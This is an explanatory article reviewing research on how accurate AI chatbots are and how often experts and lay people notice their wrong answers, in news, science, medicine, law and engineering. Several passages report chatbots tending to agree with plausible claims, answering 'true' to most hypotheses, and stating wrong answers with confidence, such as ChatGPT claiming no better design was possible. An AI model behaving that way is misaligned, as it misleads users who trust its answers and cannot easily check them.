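Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026) reports a test in which Suzgun and colleagues took questions about North American news and changed one detail in each, for example by crediting a statement to the wrong person. Four leading models answered between 88% and 96% of the original questions correctly. On the altered ones, Grok 4 got 70% right, Gemini 3 Pro 55%, Claude 4.5 Sonnet 46% and GPT-5 19%. Spotting the mistake and finding the right answer were partly separate skills. Gemini 3 Pro flagged 80% of the false details and Grok 4 flagged 59%, but Grok 4 found the correct facts more often.

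Chatbots do better with some famous falsehoods. In August 2026, the US broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, wrote 30 questions based on propaganda from Russia, China and Iran, and put them to six chatbots and four search engines. One question was why Ukraine had bombed a monastery in Kyiv that Russia had in fact shelled. *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that every chatbot spotted that falsehood. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) reports that the chatbots mostly debunked the false stories and did better than the search engines, though the AI summaries above search results did worse.

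This is a clear improvement on 2025, when chatbots gave wrong answers to 35% of the prompts in a NewsGuard test. By then they no longer declined to answer, so they got some questions wrong that they would earlier have avoided.

The availability of published corrections can explain why chatbots did well on propaganda and poorly on altered news questions. Journalists had already written about who shelled the monastery, so a chatbot could find the correction, but nobody writes an article to refute a detail that one user has misremembered. Even a published correction doesn't always prevent errors. Full Fact (2026) reported in August that several models gave misinformation about false claims circulating online, both before and after its fact checks appeared.

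ChatGPT had a similar weakness with scientific claims. Washington State University's *AI gets a D* describes an experiment in which Mesut Cicek and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether research had supported each of 719 hypotheses from papers published in business journals since 2021. They asked each question ten times in identical words. ChatGPT-3.5, the free version in 2024, was right 76.5% of the time, and ChatGPT-5 mini was right 80% of the time in 2025.

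Random guessing would get half of these true-or-false questions right, so the researchers corrected for it. If a model knows the answer to a share *k* of the questions and gets half of the rest right by guessing, its score will be *k* + (1 − *k*)/2. ChatGPT-5 mini's score of 80% then means that *k* is 60%, and the older model's 76.5% means that *k* is 53%. The university describes the result as about 60% better than chance in both years, which is a little generous to the older model and easy to misunderstand. The 60% means that ChatGPT-5 mini covered 60% of the distance between guessing and a perfect score.

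The correction still overstates ChatGPT's accuracy, because its mistakes weren't random. When research hadn't supported a hypothesis, ChatGPT recognised this only 16.4% of the time, far below the 50% expected from guessing. It mostly answered "true", which is usually right for published hypotheses because journals print more successes than failures. With 16.4% right on the false hypotheses, even a perfect record on the true ones could produce an overall score of 76.5% only if at least 72% of the hypotheses were true. A program that answered "true" every time would therefore have scored at least 72%.

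ChatGPT answered correctly in all ten attempts for only 73% of the hypotheses. For several, it answered "true" five times and "false" five times.

These were specialised questions put to small, free models, and a stronger model that searched for the paper would presumably do better. The tendency to answer "true" is more worrying for ordinary users. A hypothesis is a claim that somebody found plausible enough to test, and people often ask chatbots about similar claims, such as whether a supplement helps with sleep or whether a landlord can keep a deposit. If the model tends to agree with plausible ideas, it will do well when the user's ideas are right, which is more often the case for experts asking about their own subject than for other people.

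### Why experts find more errors

Experts notice errors that other people miss, and they also ask harder questions. Either would lead them to report more errors, but only the harder questions would make the chatbot's answers to them less accurate.

In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors*, Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues (2026) had scientists judge a system that answered questions about the scientists' own papers. Three scientists with 15 to 40 years' experience worked with the researchers to sort the mistakes in 68 answers into 20 types in seven groups. The types included invented citations, made-up technical terms and failures to combine the findings of several papers correctly. Ten other scientists then tried the scheme on answers about their own work.

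One answer described how engineers had tested a set of microphones before putting it into service. A developer of AI models noted that the answer lacked detail and left out crucial information. The scientist saw which test was missing, knew that most of the lessons for improving the equipment had come from it, and noticed that the answer put the tests in the wrong order. But when given the list of error types, the scientists seemed to notice problems they had overlooked, especially subtle fabrications and faulty citations, so even an expert's count of a chatbot's errors is probably too low.

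The study is good evidence that experts notice more errors in AI answers. But the experts also asked unusually demanding questions, such as how engineers tested a particular set of microphones, and these may have led to more errors. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need the same experts to grade answers to both specialists' and beginners' questions.

Agnoli and colleagues come close to this for health, because they graded every answer against a list that doctors had written. Where the list had only two or three points, the AI Overviews scored 77% for accuracy and completeness. Where it had eight or more, they scored 36%. Part of the gap arises because the short lists contained more advice on which doctors generally agree, and the Overviews met 91% of those points but only 43% of the points specific to a question. An AI answer is much more likely to contain the standard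 advice than the detail a specialist would add for a particular case.

An invented example shows how the two effects multiply. Suppose a chatbot gets wrong 4% of easy questions and 20% of hard ones, whatever the subject. An expert asks mostly hard questions about their own subject and mostly easy ones about everything else. They catch 80% of errors on their own subject and 10% elsewhere, as in the earlier example of the newspaper reader.

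| | Own subject | Other subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Easy questions asked | 25 | 75 |
| Hard questions asked | 75 | 25 |
| Wrong answers | 16 | 8 |
| Errors the expert notices | about 13 | about 1 |

The expert notices 16 times as many errors on their own subject as on other subjects (12.8 against 0.8, before rounding). The chatbot makes twice as many errors on their own subject because they ask harder questions, and they are eight times as likely to notice each error. They would be partly right to trust the chatbot more on other subjects, where it makes half as many errors, but they will trust it far too much if they judge by the errors they have noticed.

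### How non-experts ask

However, non-experts don't always ask easy questions. "What are the symptoms of gallstones?" has a textbook answer, but "Why does my stomach hurt after dinner?" may be hard even for a doctor, who would want to know where it hurts, for how long and what the patient ate. A patient who doesn't know which details matter may leave out an important one.

Bean, Payne, Parsons and colleagues at the University of Oxford tested this in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), a trial with 1,298 adults in the UK. Participants read medical scenarios that doctors had written, then said what might be wrong and what to do about it, from caring for themselves at home to calling an ambulance. Some used one of three chatbots, and a control group used whatever they normally would, such as a search engine.

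When the models received the full descriptions directly, they named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%, on average. The participants who used the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. They did no better than the control group.

In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers examined closely, the participant's first message gave only part of the relevant information. The models often suggested a relevant condition, but participants didn't always include it in their final answer. Small differences in wording could also affect the advice. Two people described the symptoms of the same kind of bleeding around the brain in similar terms, but one was correctly told to seek emergency care, while the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

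So a test of what a model knows can greatly overstate what a non-expert gets from it. A doctor trying the same chatbot would probably supply the relevant details without thinking about it, and so overestimate how well it serves patients. Hard questions have the opposite effect, making the chatbot look less reliable to an expert than it is. Which effect is larger probably depends on the question. For general facts that thousands of people have written about, a non-expert can expect better accuracy than experts see on their own specialised questions. For advice about the non-expert's own circumstances, accuracy may well be worse.

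Accuracy may also depend somewhat on who is asking, even when the question is the same. Suzgun and colleagues cite experiments by Poole-Dayan and colleagues (2026) in which chatbots gave less accurate answers to users who had weaker English or were from outside the United States.

The Oxford trial used GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, all from April and May 2024, so the models were already old when the results appeared. Later models recall facts much better, as the rise from near 0 to 54 on Artificial Analysis's test shows, and some of the medical advice looks better too. Agnoli and colleagues put 413 emergency questions to Google in September 2026, and 95% got an answer that recommended care with the right urgency. That measure differs from the one in the Oxford trial, but a system that picks the right course of action only about half the time would be unlikely to do so well.

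The 2024 models in the trial already named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time when they had the whole description, so better knowledge can't fix the main problem. A model that detects missing details and asks for them would help. In September 2026, Google's AI Overviews earned only 32% of the points for awareness of context. Their lowest score for accuracy and completeness, 27%, came in a group of questions that included those with missing details. This should be easier for a chatbot than for a search page, because a chatbot can ask a question and wait for the reply. Only a new trial with members of the public would show how much that helps, since people would still have to answer the chatbot's questions and act on its advice.

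## How often do non-experts notice a wrong answer?

A wrong AI answer does little harm if the reader can tell it is wrong. To measure how often people can, researchers have mostly planted errors in a chatbot's answers and counted the ones people caught. The rates range from about 15% to nearly 60%, and much of the difference seems to depend on how hard the errors were to spot and whether people knew there were errors.

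### A statistics tutor that made mistakes

In *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?*, Li, Song and colleagues (2025) gave people better conditions for catching errors than most chatbot users have. They built a chatbot to teach introductory statistics and programmed it to make specific factual errors about the material. The 177 participants, who were college students and adult learners, worked through practice problems and could ask the chatbot for help, consult an online textbook or search the web. A button under every reply let them report a problem, and the researchers paid a small bonus to encourage reports.

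On average, learners had only about a 15% chance of successfully reporting an error, according to Stevens News' *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (2025), an article from Li's institute. Learners who encountered errors got 25% to 30% of the practice problems right, compared with 60% to 66% on the same problems for a group whose chatbot made no errors. This was a quasi-experiment, which generally means that people weren't assigned to groups entirely at random. Other differences between the groups may therefore explain part of the gap, but they seem unlikely to explain 30 points.

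The practice scores also help interpret the 15%. A learner who noticed an error but didn't report it could still have solved the problem correctly. Few learners solved it correctly, so most of those who reported nothing had probably believed the chatbot, or at least had no better answer.

Non-native English speakers and learners with little chatbot experience were less likely to report errors, but practice scores fell most among women and people who had known less statistics at the start. Learners who know less plausibly depend more on the chatbot, but it is less clear why women's scores fell more.

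Learners who trusted the chatbot less reported more of its errors correctly. Similarly, Yazan and colleagues found that people who trusted chatbots more did worse on multiple-choice questions when the chatbot was wrong. Neither result shows that lowering trust would help people spot errors, since people who know more may also trust less.

### Why beginners check the wrong answers

Some of the statistics learners checked a reply only if it conflicted with what they already knew. This saves time and works for someone who knows the subject well, but most errors don't conflict with anything a beginner believes, so beginners who rely on it leave those errors unchecked.

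Suppose, using invented numbers, that a beginner knows the right answer to 15% of questions, has a mistaken belief about 25% and has no view on the other 60%. A chatbot answers 100 of these questions and gets ten wrong, with the same error rate in each group. The beginner has no view on six of the ten, so nothing seems wrong and they don't check. They know the right answer to one or two. They have mistaken beliefs about the other two or three, and will check those only if their mistake differs from the chatbot's.

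The beginner's mistaken beliefs conflict with 22 or 23 of the chatbot's 90 right answers. The beginner therefore makes about 25 checks and catches at most four of the ten errors. Most of these checks are of answers that were right. They may teach the beginner that their own beliefs were wrong, but they don't catch the six errors on which the beginner had no view.

The rule misleads a beginner who makes the same mistake as the chatbot, because the agreement looks like confirmation. Feeling familiar with the topic doesn't help either. In the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, people who felt more familiar with a topic did worse when the chatbot was wrong.

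Other learners in the statistics study didn't check because they assumed the chatbot knew better, especially when the topic was new to them. Li suggests teachers might wait until later in a course to introduce such chatbots, when students have learned the basics and are revising for a test. The chatbot's design may matter too. In *Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots*, Li, Song and colleagues (2026) found that a less wordy chatbot helped learners spot errors of logic.

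### Errors that anyone could have found

People miss errors even when they need no knowledge of the subject to find them. *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) asked 180 adults to use an AI assistant for everyday decisions, such as choosing a car or arranging a group dinner. Each scenario's list of requirements stayed on the screen beside the assistant's reply. Every participant saw three replies, two of which broke one requirement each. In one scenario, the user needed a smart lock installed within a week, but the faulty reply recommended an arrangement that would take two. The product information in the replies was accurate, so participants only had to compare the reply with the list to find the error.

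The study was mainly about clarifying questions. Before answering half of the participants, the assistant asked two questions about their preferences, such as whether they would rather fit the lock themselves. The faulty reply then matched the preference but still missed the deadline.

Participants could ask for changes to any part of a reply. Those who got no clarifying questions named the fault in 38% of the faulty replies, compared with 30% for those who did, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. The questions did make people more willing to use a faulty reply unchanged, which they did 52% of the time, compared with 39% without the questions. They also spent less time reading, an average of 55 seconds instead of 81. People who got questions named 23% of the faults in the parts of the decision the assistant had asked about and 37% of the faults elsewhere. They may have felt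 that a point they had already discussed was settled.

These participants knew to compare each reply with the requirements, but the instructions never mentioned errors. They wrongly reported a broken requirement in only about 1% of all cases, so the people who named faults weren't just guessing.

Broken requirements were also easier to notice than factual errors. In a pilot with 21 people, six identified a reply that broke a requirement, but only one identified a reply that contradicted its own source. The researchers then dropped factual errors from the main study because they expected too few people to find them. The pilot was small, but its result fits the main study, where people opened no sources for more than half of the replies.

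### Noticing an error without reporting it

At the end of the session, Zheng and colleagues explained each fault and asked participants whether they had noticed it. Participants said they had noticed 50% of the faults without clarifying questions and 40% with them. Both figures are higher than the share they had named before the explanation. In each group, participants said they had suspected something was wrong in a further 23% of cases. The table combines the two groups.

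| What the participant said afterwards | Number of faulty replies | Left the faulty part unchanged | Named the fault at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticed the fault | 162 | 24% | 72% |
| Suspected something was wrong | 84 | 90% | 1% |
| Noticed nothing | 114 | 92% | 4% |

Some people notice an error and don't report it. A few may have decided to accept a lock that came a week late. People who only suspected a problem left the faulty part unchanged about as often as people who noticed nothing.

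When asked afterwards, participants probably overstated how much they had noticed, because a fault seems obvious once someone has explained it. But in 4% of the cases where they said they had noticed nothing, they had named the fault in writing a few minutes earlier. Across both groups, participants named 34% of the faults and later said they had noticed 45%, and the true detection rate is probably between the two.

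The statistics learners reported 15% of the errors. If they failed to report errors they had noticed at a similar rate, they noticed about 20%. The bonus for reports should have made them more likely to report what they noticed, so the true figure may be lower.

### Telling people to look for errors

Detection improves when people have been warned, but less than one might hope. For *Fakes of Varying Shades* (2024), Nahar, Seo and colleagues had GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2023, write three answers to each question: one true, one with a subtle fabrication and one with an obvious fabrication. In one set, the true answer gave a colour as white. The subtle fabrication changed it to pale violet, and the obvious one changed it to brilliant neon green and called this a closely guarded secret of the world's space agencies.

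The 419 participants each rated the accuracy of 18 answers, six of each type. About half also saw a notice, modelled on ChatGPT's own, warning that the answers might contain inaccurate information.

| | No warning | Warning |
|---|---|---|
| Subtle errors rated inaccurate | 25% | 32% |
| Obvious errors rated inaccurate | 48% | 57% |
| Average rating of true answers (out of 5) | 3.98 | 4.00 |

Ratings of true answers hardly changed, so the warning made people a little better at telling true answers from false ones, but they still missed about two thirds of the subtle errors. Both groups also rated every answer for accuracy, which ordinary users don't do. People who see the same notice under every reply for a year may stop reading it, and a single session can't show whether that happens.

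*VArsity* (Talkington and Molzahn, 2025) describes an assessment in which engineering students had a much stronger hint, because they knew the answer contained errors. In spring 2025, 30 students in a Georgia Tech course on electric power had to find, explain and correct the errors in a solution written by ChatGPT o1. They had some training; students usually take the course at the end of their first degree or the start of graduate school.

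The problem was to choose the parts of a circuit so that it would handle a demand that varied over a range 96 units wide as well as possible. The mathematics is the same as for placing two bus stops on a straight road 96 metres long so that the longest walk to a stop is as short as possible. ChatGPT in effect put the stops at the two ends, which leaves a person in the middle with 48 metres to walk. Putting them a quarter and three quarters of the way along, the best arrangement, reduces the longest walk to 24 metres. ChatGPT also gave a wrong figure for how well its design would perform and claimed that no better design was possible.

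| Errors found | Students |
|---|---|
| All three | 11 |
| Two | 5 |
| One | 7 |
| None | 7 |

The students made 50 of the 90 possible detections (56%). One student had solved the problem before looking at ChatGPT's solution, got the same wrong answer, and then didn't know how to continue. Solving a problem independently is usually a good check, but it gave this student false reassurance because setting the ends of a range to zero is a natural step for a person as well as a model.

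Finding an error didn't always lead to the right answer, either. Only about half of the class corrected the main errors, apart from minor slips.

An earlier class found ChatGPT's mistakes much easier to spot. In autumn 2023, Talkington and Molzahn gave 28 students a GPT-4 solution to a similar problem. It contained nearly a dozen significant errors, including a value that was wrong by a factor of about a thousand, and 21 of the students found all or nearly all of them. The average student in 2025 missed 1.3 of o1's three errors. A student in 2023 who found ten of GPT-4's eleven would have missed only one, although GPT-4's solution was far worse. The comparison is rough, because the two classes had different students and different problems and the teachers analysed the marks only afterwards, but it suggests that a better model can make fewer errors that are each harder to notice.

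That trade-off disappears when a model makes no errors, because there are none to miss. OpenAI's o3 model, released at the end of the spring 2025 course, solved both problems essentially correctly.

### Planted and natural errors

The errors in the engineering class were ChatGPT's own, whereas Li, Zheng and Nahar and their colleagues all designed theirs. The big advantage of planting errors is that researchers know where every one is. With natural errors, they can count only the ones they find, and if experts overlook some, the measured detection rate will be too high.

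Planted errors may be easier or harder to notice than natural ones. Chatbots will rarely tell people something as odd as that space agencies have a secret about neon green, so the 48% for obvious errors is probably a poor guide to everyday use. Natural errors may more often match the reader's own misconceptions. Talkington and Molzahn remark that recent models' logical errors are often so similar to students' errors that a teacher may be unable to tell whether a student copied a wrong solution or thought of it.

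Planted errors are also usually much more common than real ones. Two out of three responses were faulty in both the study by Zheng and colleagues and the one by Nahar and colleagues. People have less reason to check an answer closely after reading fifty good ones in a row than after catching an error, so detection rates in ordinary use may well be lower than in these experiments.

### Wrong answers that replace right ones

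A missed error does no extra harm if the person would have been wrong anyway, so measuring the harm requires a comparison group with no AI. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments that each included such a group. The 3,132 participants answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's kit in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could always decline to answer. Some had access to an AI model, Step 3.5 Flash, and the researchers had picked details that this model nearly always got wrong.

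When participants earned no money for correct answers, those without the AI got 27.5% of the questions right, and those with it got 9.2% right. The researchers assigned participants to the groups at random, so those with the AI would presumably have got about 27.5% right on their own. The AI therefore led them to give wrong answers to roughly two thirds or more of the questions they would otherwise have got right.

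The AI also made people much less likely to say "I don't know". In the first experiment, people declined to answer 36% of the questions without the AI and 6% with it. When the AI's answer appeared without anyone asking for it, as it does at the top of a search page, the share fell from 35% to 1%. In the one experiment that measured confidence, when there was no bonus, confidence averaged 30 out of 100 among people without the AI and 76 among people with it.

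Financial incentives helped a little. In one experiment, some participants gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining, with a reminder beside every question. Those with the AI got 16% right, got 76% wrong and declined 8%, losing an average of about 6 cents per question. Those without the AI got 27% right, declined 41% and lost about half a cent per question. Anyone who noticed that the AI was unreliable could have broken even by declining every question.

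These people had no obvious way of knowing how bad the model was on these questions, and accepting its answers would have been sensible if it had been right as often as chatbots are on most factual questions. Stronger models, including GPT-5.5, often got five of the six questions right. The experiments show how completely people can fail to notice that an AI is wrong almost every time, but they don't measure how often people would be misled by one that is usually right.

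### Medical and legal advice

An unnoticed error could do the most damage in medicine and law. Studies in both fields have found that people like AI advice at least as much as a professional's, but this is worrying only if the AI advice is worse.

Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, had GPT-3 answer 150 patient questions that doctors had already answered on HealthTap, an online health service. Four doctors rated 56% of the AI answers as high accuracy and 44% as low accuracy. In one experiment, 96 members of the public read a mix of doctors' and AI answers without knowing the source of each, and judged whether each was valid.

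| Type of answer | Judged valid |
|---|---|
| AI, high accuracy | 95% |
| AI, low accuracy | 87% |
| Doctor | 81% |

People rejected only 13% of the low-accuracy answers, and they rejected the doctors' answers slightly more often. They were also about as willing to follow the low-accuracy advice as the doctors' advice, although they were only imagining themselves as the patient. In a separate experiment, people who guessed whether a doctor or an AI had written an answer were right about half the time, as expected by chance.

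One patient asked whether lung reduction surgery would fix subcutaneous emphysema, air trapped under the skin. The AI's answer was that it might, but wasn't guaranteed to. The doctor said no, and explained that the air usually comes from a collapsed lung, which doctors treat by draining the air through a tube. Someone who has never heard of the condition could easily believe either answer.

But the low-accuracy answers weren't all plainly wrong, because an answer could get that label if one doctor called it accurate and the other three said "maybe". The graders also seem to have known that an AI had written the answers, which probably affected their marks. When other doctors graded answers written by the AI and by doctors without knowing the source, they found no significant difference in accuracy. Doctors who knew the source rated the AI answers lower.

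The study is therefore good evidence that the public can't easily pick out the weaker AI answers. It is poor evidence that people prefer bad AI advice to good advice from a doctor, because the AI advice may not have been worse across all the questions. The doctors' answers were short and sometimes hard to follow, and participants said they understood the AI answers better. GPT-3 is also very old, and current models would produce fewer poor answers.

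*Objection Overruled!* (Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 288 people in the UK. They used 18 legal questions about traffic, planning and property, each with one answer from ChatGPT-4o and one from a specialist lawyer. On a scale from 1 to 9, people who didn't know the source rated their confidence in acting on the advice at 7.23 for ChatGPT and 6.74 for the lawyers. In a second experiment, ChatGPT's lead was smaller, at 7.08 to 6.82. The gap almost disappeared when the researchers labelled each answer with its source.

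In the third experiment, a new group tried to tell ChatGPT's advice from lawyers' advice. Given one answer of each kind, they would have correctly identified which was which about 59% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. This makes it unlikely that people preferred ChatGPT's advice only because they thought a lawyer wrote it. They may have liked its style. ChatGPT's answers were shorter, averaging 124 words against the lawyers' 170, but used more complex language, which readers may have mistaken for expertise. The lawyers were also writing one-paragraph summaries, which they would rarely give a client.

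Schneiders and colleagues didn't check whether any of the advice was correct, so the ratings they collected can't show that people failed to notice errors. But a few of the answers they print suggest that ChatGPT's advice was sometimes worse than the lawyers'. In one case, the council had refused permission for a metal fence and told the owner to put up a plain timber one. ChatGPT's answer treated the council's position as correct and advised the owner to comply. The lawyer explained that a fence within the height limits doesn't normally need planning permission, and that the rules don't restrict its material or colour unless the property is listed or in a protected area.

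Another question gave a garbled name for a traffic law. The lawyer worked out which Act the notice probably referred to, while ChatGPT repeated the wrong name and based its advice on it. If the lawyers were right, both of ChatGPT's answers had faults that mattered. But someone who had never read the planning rules would see two confident paragraphs about a fence, and only the lawyer's would contain any hint that the council might be wrong.

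## Does knowing a subject protect people from wrong answers?

Knowing a subject helps people notice errors in AI answers, but less than Crichton assumed in his story. A planning lawyer would probably have seen what was wrong with ChatGPT's advice about the fence. But most of the evidence comes from doctors, who sometimes give up a correct diagnosis because an AI has suggested a wrong one.

### Experts and lay people on the same task

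The simplest test would be to give experts and lay people the same AI answers, some of them wrong, and count the errors each group caught. Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024), in *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs*, came fairly close to this in dietetics and mental health. They wrote 25 requests for advice in each field, and two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and the older GPT-3.5, answered each one. Ten dietitians and ten lay people chose the better answer to each dietetics request, and ten clinical psychologists and ten lay people did the same for mental health. A third model, GPT-4, also judged which answers were better.

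| | Dietetics | Mental health |
|---|---|---|
| Lay people agreed with the AI judge | 80% | 80% |
| Specialists agreed with the AI judge | 64% | 60% |
| Specialists agreed with one another | 75% | 72% |

The specialists agreed with the judge only a little more often than the 50% expected by chance when choosing between two answers. When the researchers told the judge to act as a dietitian or a psychologist, it agreed with the specialists four percentage points more often and with lay people four points less often.

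Agreement here means preferring the same answer. Nobody marked the answers right or wrong, so the lay people who sided with the judge may have been choosing the more accurate answer. The figures also don't show how often lay people and specialists disagreed with each other. In dietetics, lay people differed from the judge on 20% of the requests and dietitians on 36%. The two groups could have agreed with each other on anywhere from 44% of the requests, if those two sets didn't overlap, to 84%, if the 20% all fell within the 36%. The higher figure is more than the dietitians agreed among themselves.

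The specialists' reasons are more informative than the percentages. One dietitian rejected an answer because it made a misleading claim about carbohydrates and risk. A psychologist called another answer harmful because it gave a probable diagnosis based on a couple of vague symptoms. The AI judge often overlooked such problems and tended to favour the more detailed answer. The lay people only had to say which answer was better overall, so they may have missed the same problems or just cared about them less.

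In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) gave doctors a task with a known right answer, on which ordinary internet users had already done badly. The doctors imagined 60 patients with an invented disease and decided whether to give each one a new drug. The researchers told them that an AI had classified half of the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and the other half as much less so. The labels were worthless, because the drug worked equally well in both groups. After each decision, the screen showed whether the patient had recovered.

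In the second experiment in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, 70% of patients recovered with or without the drug, so it had no effect. The 118 doctors gave it to 78% of patients labelled "highly sensitive" and 37% of the others. They then rated its effectiveness at 68 out of 100 for the first group and 47 for the second, when the right answer was 0 for both. The internet users had made the same two mistakes.

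The labels led doctors to collect evidence that seemed to confirm them. A doctor who treated 78% of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients would have seen about 16 recover with the drug and about five without it. The recovery rate was the same with and without the drug, but 16 recoveries look like a success. In the other group, about eight would have recovered with the drug and 13 without it.

Because the disease was invented, these doctors couldn't use what they knew about medicine. They could have used their training in how to judge evidence, but mostly didn't. It is also fairly sensible to follow a classification system for a disease you have never heard of when you have no reason to think the system is faulty. So the experiments show that a medical degree alone doesn't make people good at correcting an AI, but they don't test how well doctors catch errors about diseases they know.

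### Doctors who saw wrong advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial run in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. (Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion despite evidence against it.) The 44 doctors had all completed a 20-hour course on using AI, which included how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases involving real diseases, and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations or ignore them. Half of the doctors saw the recommendations unaltered, while the other half saw a set in which the researchers had put deliberate errors into three of the six.

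The doctors with unaltered recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those with the altered set scored 73.3%. The first group's first choice of diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for the second group.

These averages understate the effect of a wrong recommendation, because half of the cases in the second group came with good advice. If those doctors did as well as the first group on these cases, they must have got only about 62% of the other three right to average 76.1%. With wrong advice, they would then have missed nearly three more diagnoses in every ten. But every doctor in the trial had some AI advice, so part of the gap may come from lacking good advice rather than following bad advice.

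Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by recording each doctor's answer before showing the AI's answer (*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*). The 46 doctors worked in dermatology in 21 countries, and each answered 16 questions. They then saw an answer from CORA, a system that searches medical texts and links to its sources, and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

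In 48 cases, the doctor's first answer was right and CORA's was wrong. The doctors gave up their right answer in 17 of these, or 35%. They did so in 15 of the 23 cases where they thought CORA's sources supported its answer, and in two of the 25 where they didn't.

The doctors also rejected a lot of good advice. In 171 cases, they had been wrong and CORA was right, but they did not adopt its answer in 61 of them. These numbers imply that CORA was right 87.5% of the time, so a doctor who accepted all its answers would have done better than the doctors did, on average, by using their judgement. Medical Economics reports that people's distrust of accurate algorithms is strongest among highly trained experts, including doctors. The dermatologists rejected right advice about as readily as they accepted wrong advice, but rejecting right advice led to more errors because CORA was usually right when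 they disagreed with it. With a less accurate system, more of their errors would have come from accepting wrong advice.

Doctors may also go along with a wrong diagnosis more or less often depending on how the AI presents it. In a randomised experiment by Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, 2026), 101 US radiologists each diagnosed 20 cases, most of them with help from GPT-4. The errors were GPT-4's own. When it gave a single wrong diagnosis with little or no explanation, the radiologists' answers matched it 25% to 31% of the time. When it gave a ranked list of five diagnoses and the top one was wrong, their answers matched the top one 63% to 80% of the time.

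The AI's suggestions don't cause all of this agreement, because a hard case can mislead a doctor and a model in the same way. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, thirteen family doctors in Madrid held 260 consultations with simulated patients whose cases were chosen to be difficult. An AI assistant produced suggestions every time but displayed them in only about half of the consultations. When its main suggestion was wrong, the doctor's first diagnosis matched it 57% of the time if it was displayed and 40% of the time if it was hidden. Seeing the wrong suggestion may therefore have added only about 17 percentage points, and in such a small study even that could be due to chance. The assistant still helped overall, as the doctors' final lists of up to three diagnoses included the right one in 75% of consultations with it and 65%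 without.

The best evidence that more knowledge gives more protection comes from an older experiment that didn't involve a language model. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes how Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms alongside suggestions supposedly from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

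| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

The three groups were almost equally accurate when the suggestions were right, so the gap between them would be hard to notice in routine work. When the suggestions were wrong, the very experienced radiologists were right about twice as often as the others, but they still got more than half of those mammograms wrong.

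*A large language model for complex cardiology care* is more encouraging. In that trial, general cardiologists worked with AMIE, Google's medical AI, and reported clinically significant hallucinations in 6.5% of its responses. Cardiologists overseeing the system caught hallucinations most of the time, and their assessments with it contained fewer errors overall. Many of the hallucinations were mild, such as assuming the patient's sex or describing a feature that the heart scan report didn't mention. A careful reader can find such errors by checking the report. Because the 6.5% figure comes from the cardiologists' own reports, it excludes any hallucinations they missed.

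AI can also mislead experts outside medicine. In a 2023 experiment, Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave management consultants a business problem they had designed to be too hard for GPT-4. The consultants who used GPT-4 got it right less often than those who didn't.

### Knowing the answer or working it out

These experts were in a slightly different position from Crichton's newspaper reader. Gell-Mann, reading about physics, already knew what the article should have said. A radiologist looking at a new scan knows a lot about scans but doesn't know what is wrong with the patient, and has to work it out with the AI's suggestion already on the screen. Illingworth was in Gell-Mann's position when he caught the invented 27%.

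Crichton's first claim is therefore probably right about facts experts know by heart, but much weaker for questions they have to think about. Experts have little reason to ask a chatbot about things they know by heart, except to test it. A tax adviser won't ask for the basic rate of income tax, but may well ask how two obscure rules interact. If the adviser judges the chatbot by the errors they notice, they will probably underestimate how often it is wrong about obscure rules, even though tax is their own subject.

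### When people only feel they know

What people know about a subject, as measured by a test, determines whether they can recognise an error, but whether they look for one probably depends more on how familiar the subject feels. The people most at risk are those who feel familiar with a subject but know little about it.

Suppose a chatbot wrongly tells someone never to drink alcohol with amoxicillin, a common antibiotic. A pharmacist knows that this warning applies to a few other antibiotics, such as metronidazole. Someone who has never heard of the rule may be surprised enough to look it up. But someone who once took metronidazole, and vaguely remembers that antibiotics and alcohol don't mix, will get the answer they expected.

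Half-remembered beliefs like this one often contain some truth, and so do many of a chatbot's errors, so the two can match more easily. This may partly explain why, in the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, people who felt more familiar with a topic did worse when the chatbot was wrong.

Using AI can make people overestimate how well they are doing. Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024), in *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, had 246 US adults solve 20 logic problems from the Law School Admission Test with ChatGPT-4o. The problems needed no knowledge of law, and participants had to send ChatGPT at least one message about each. They got about 13 right on average, three more than people who had done the same problems without AI in an earlier study. But they thought they had got about 17 right.

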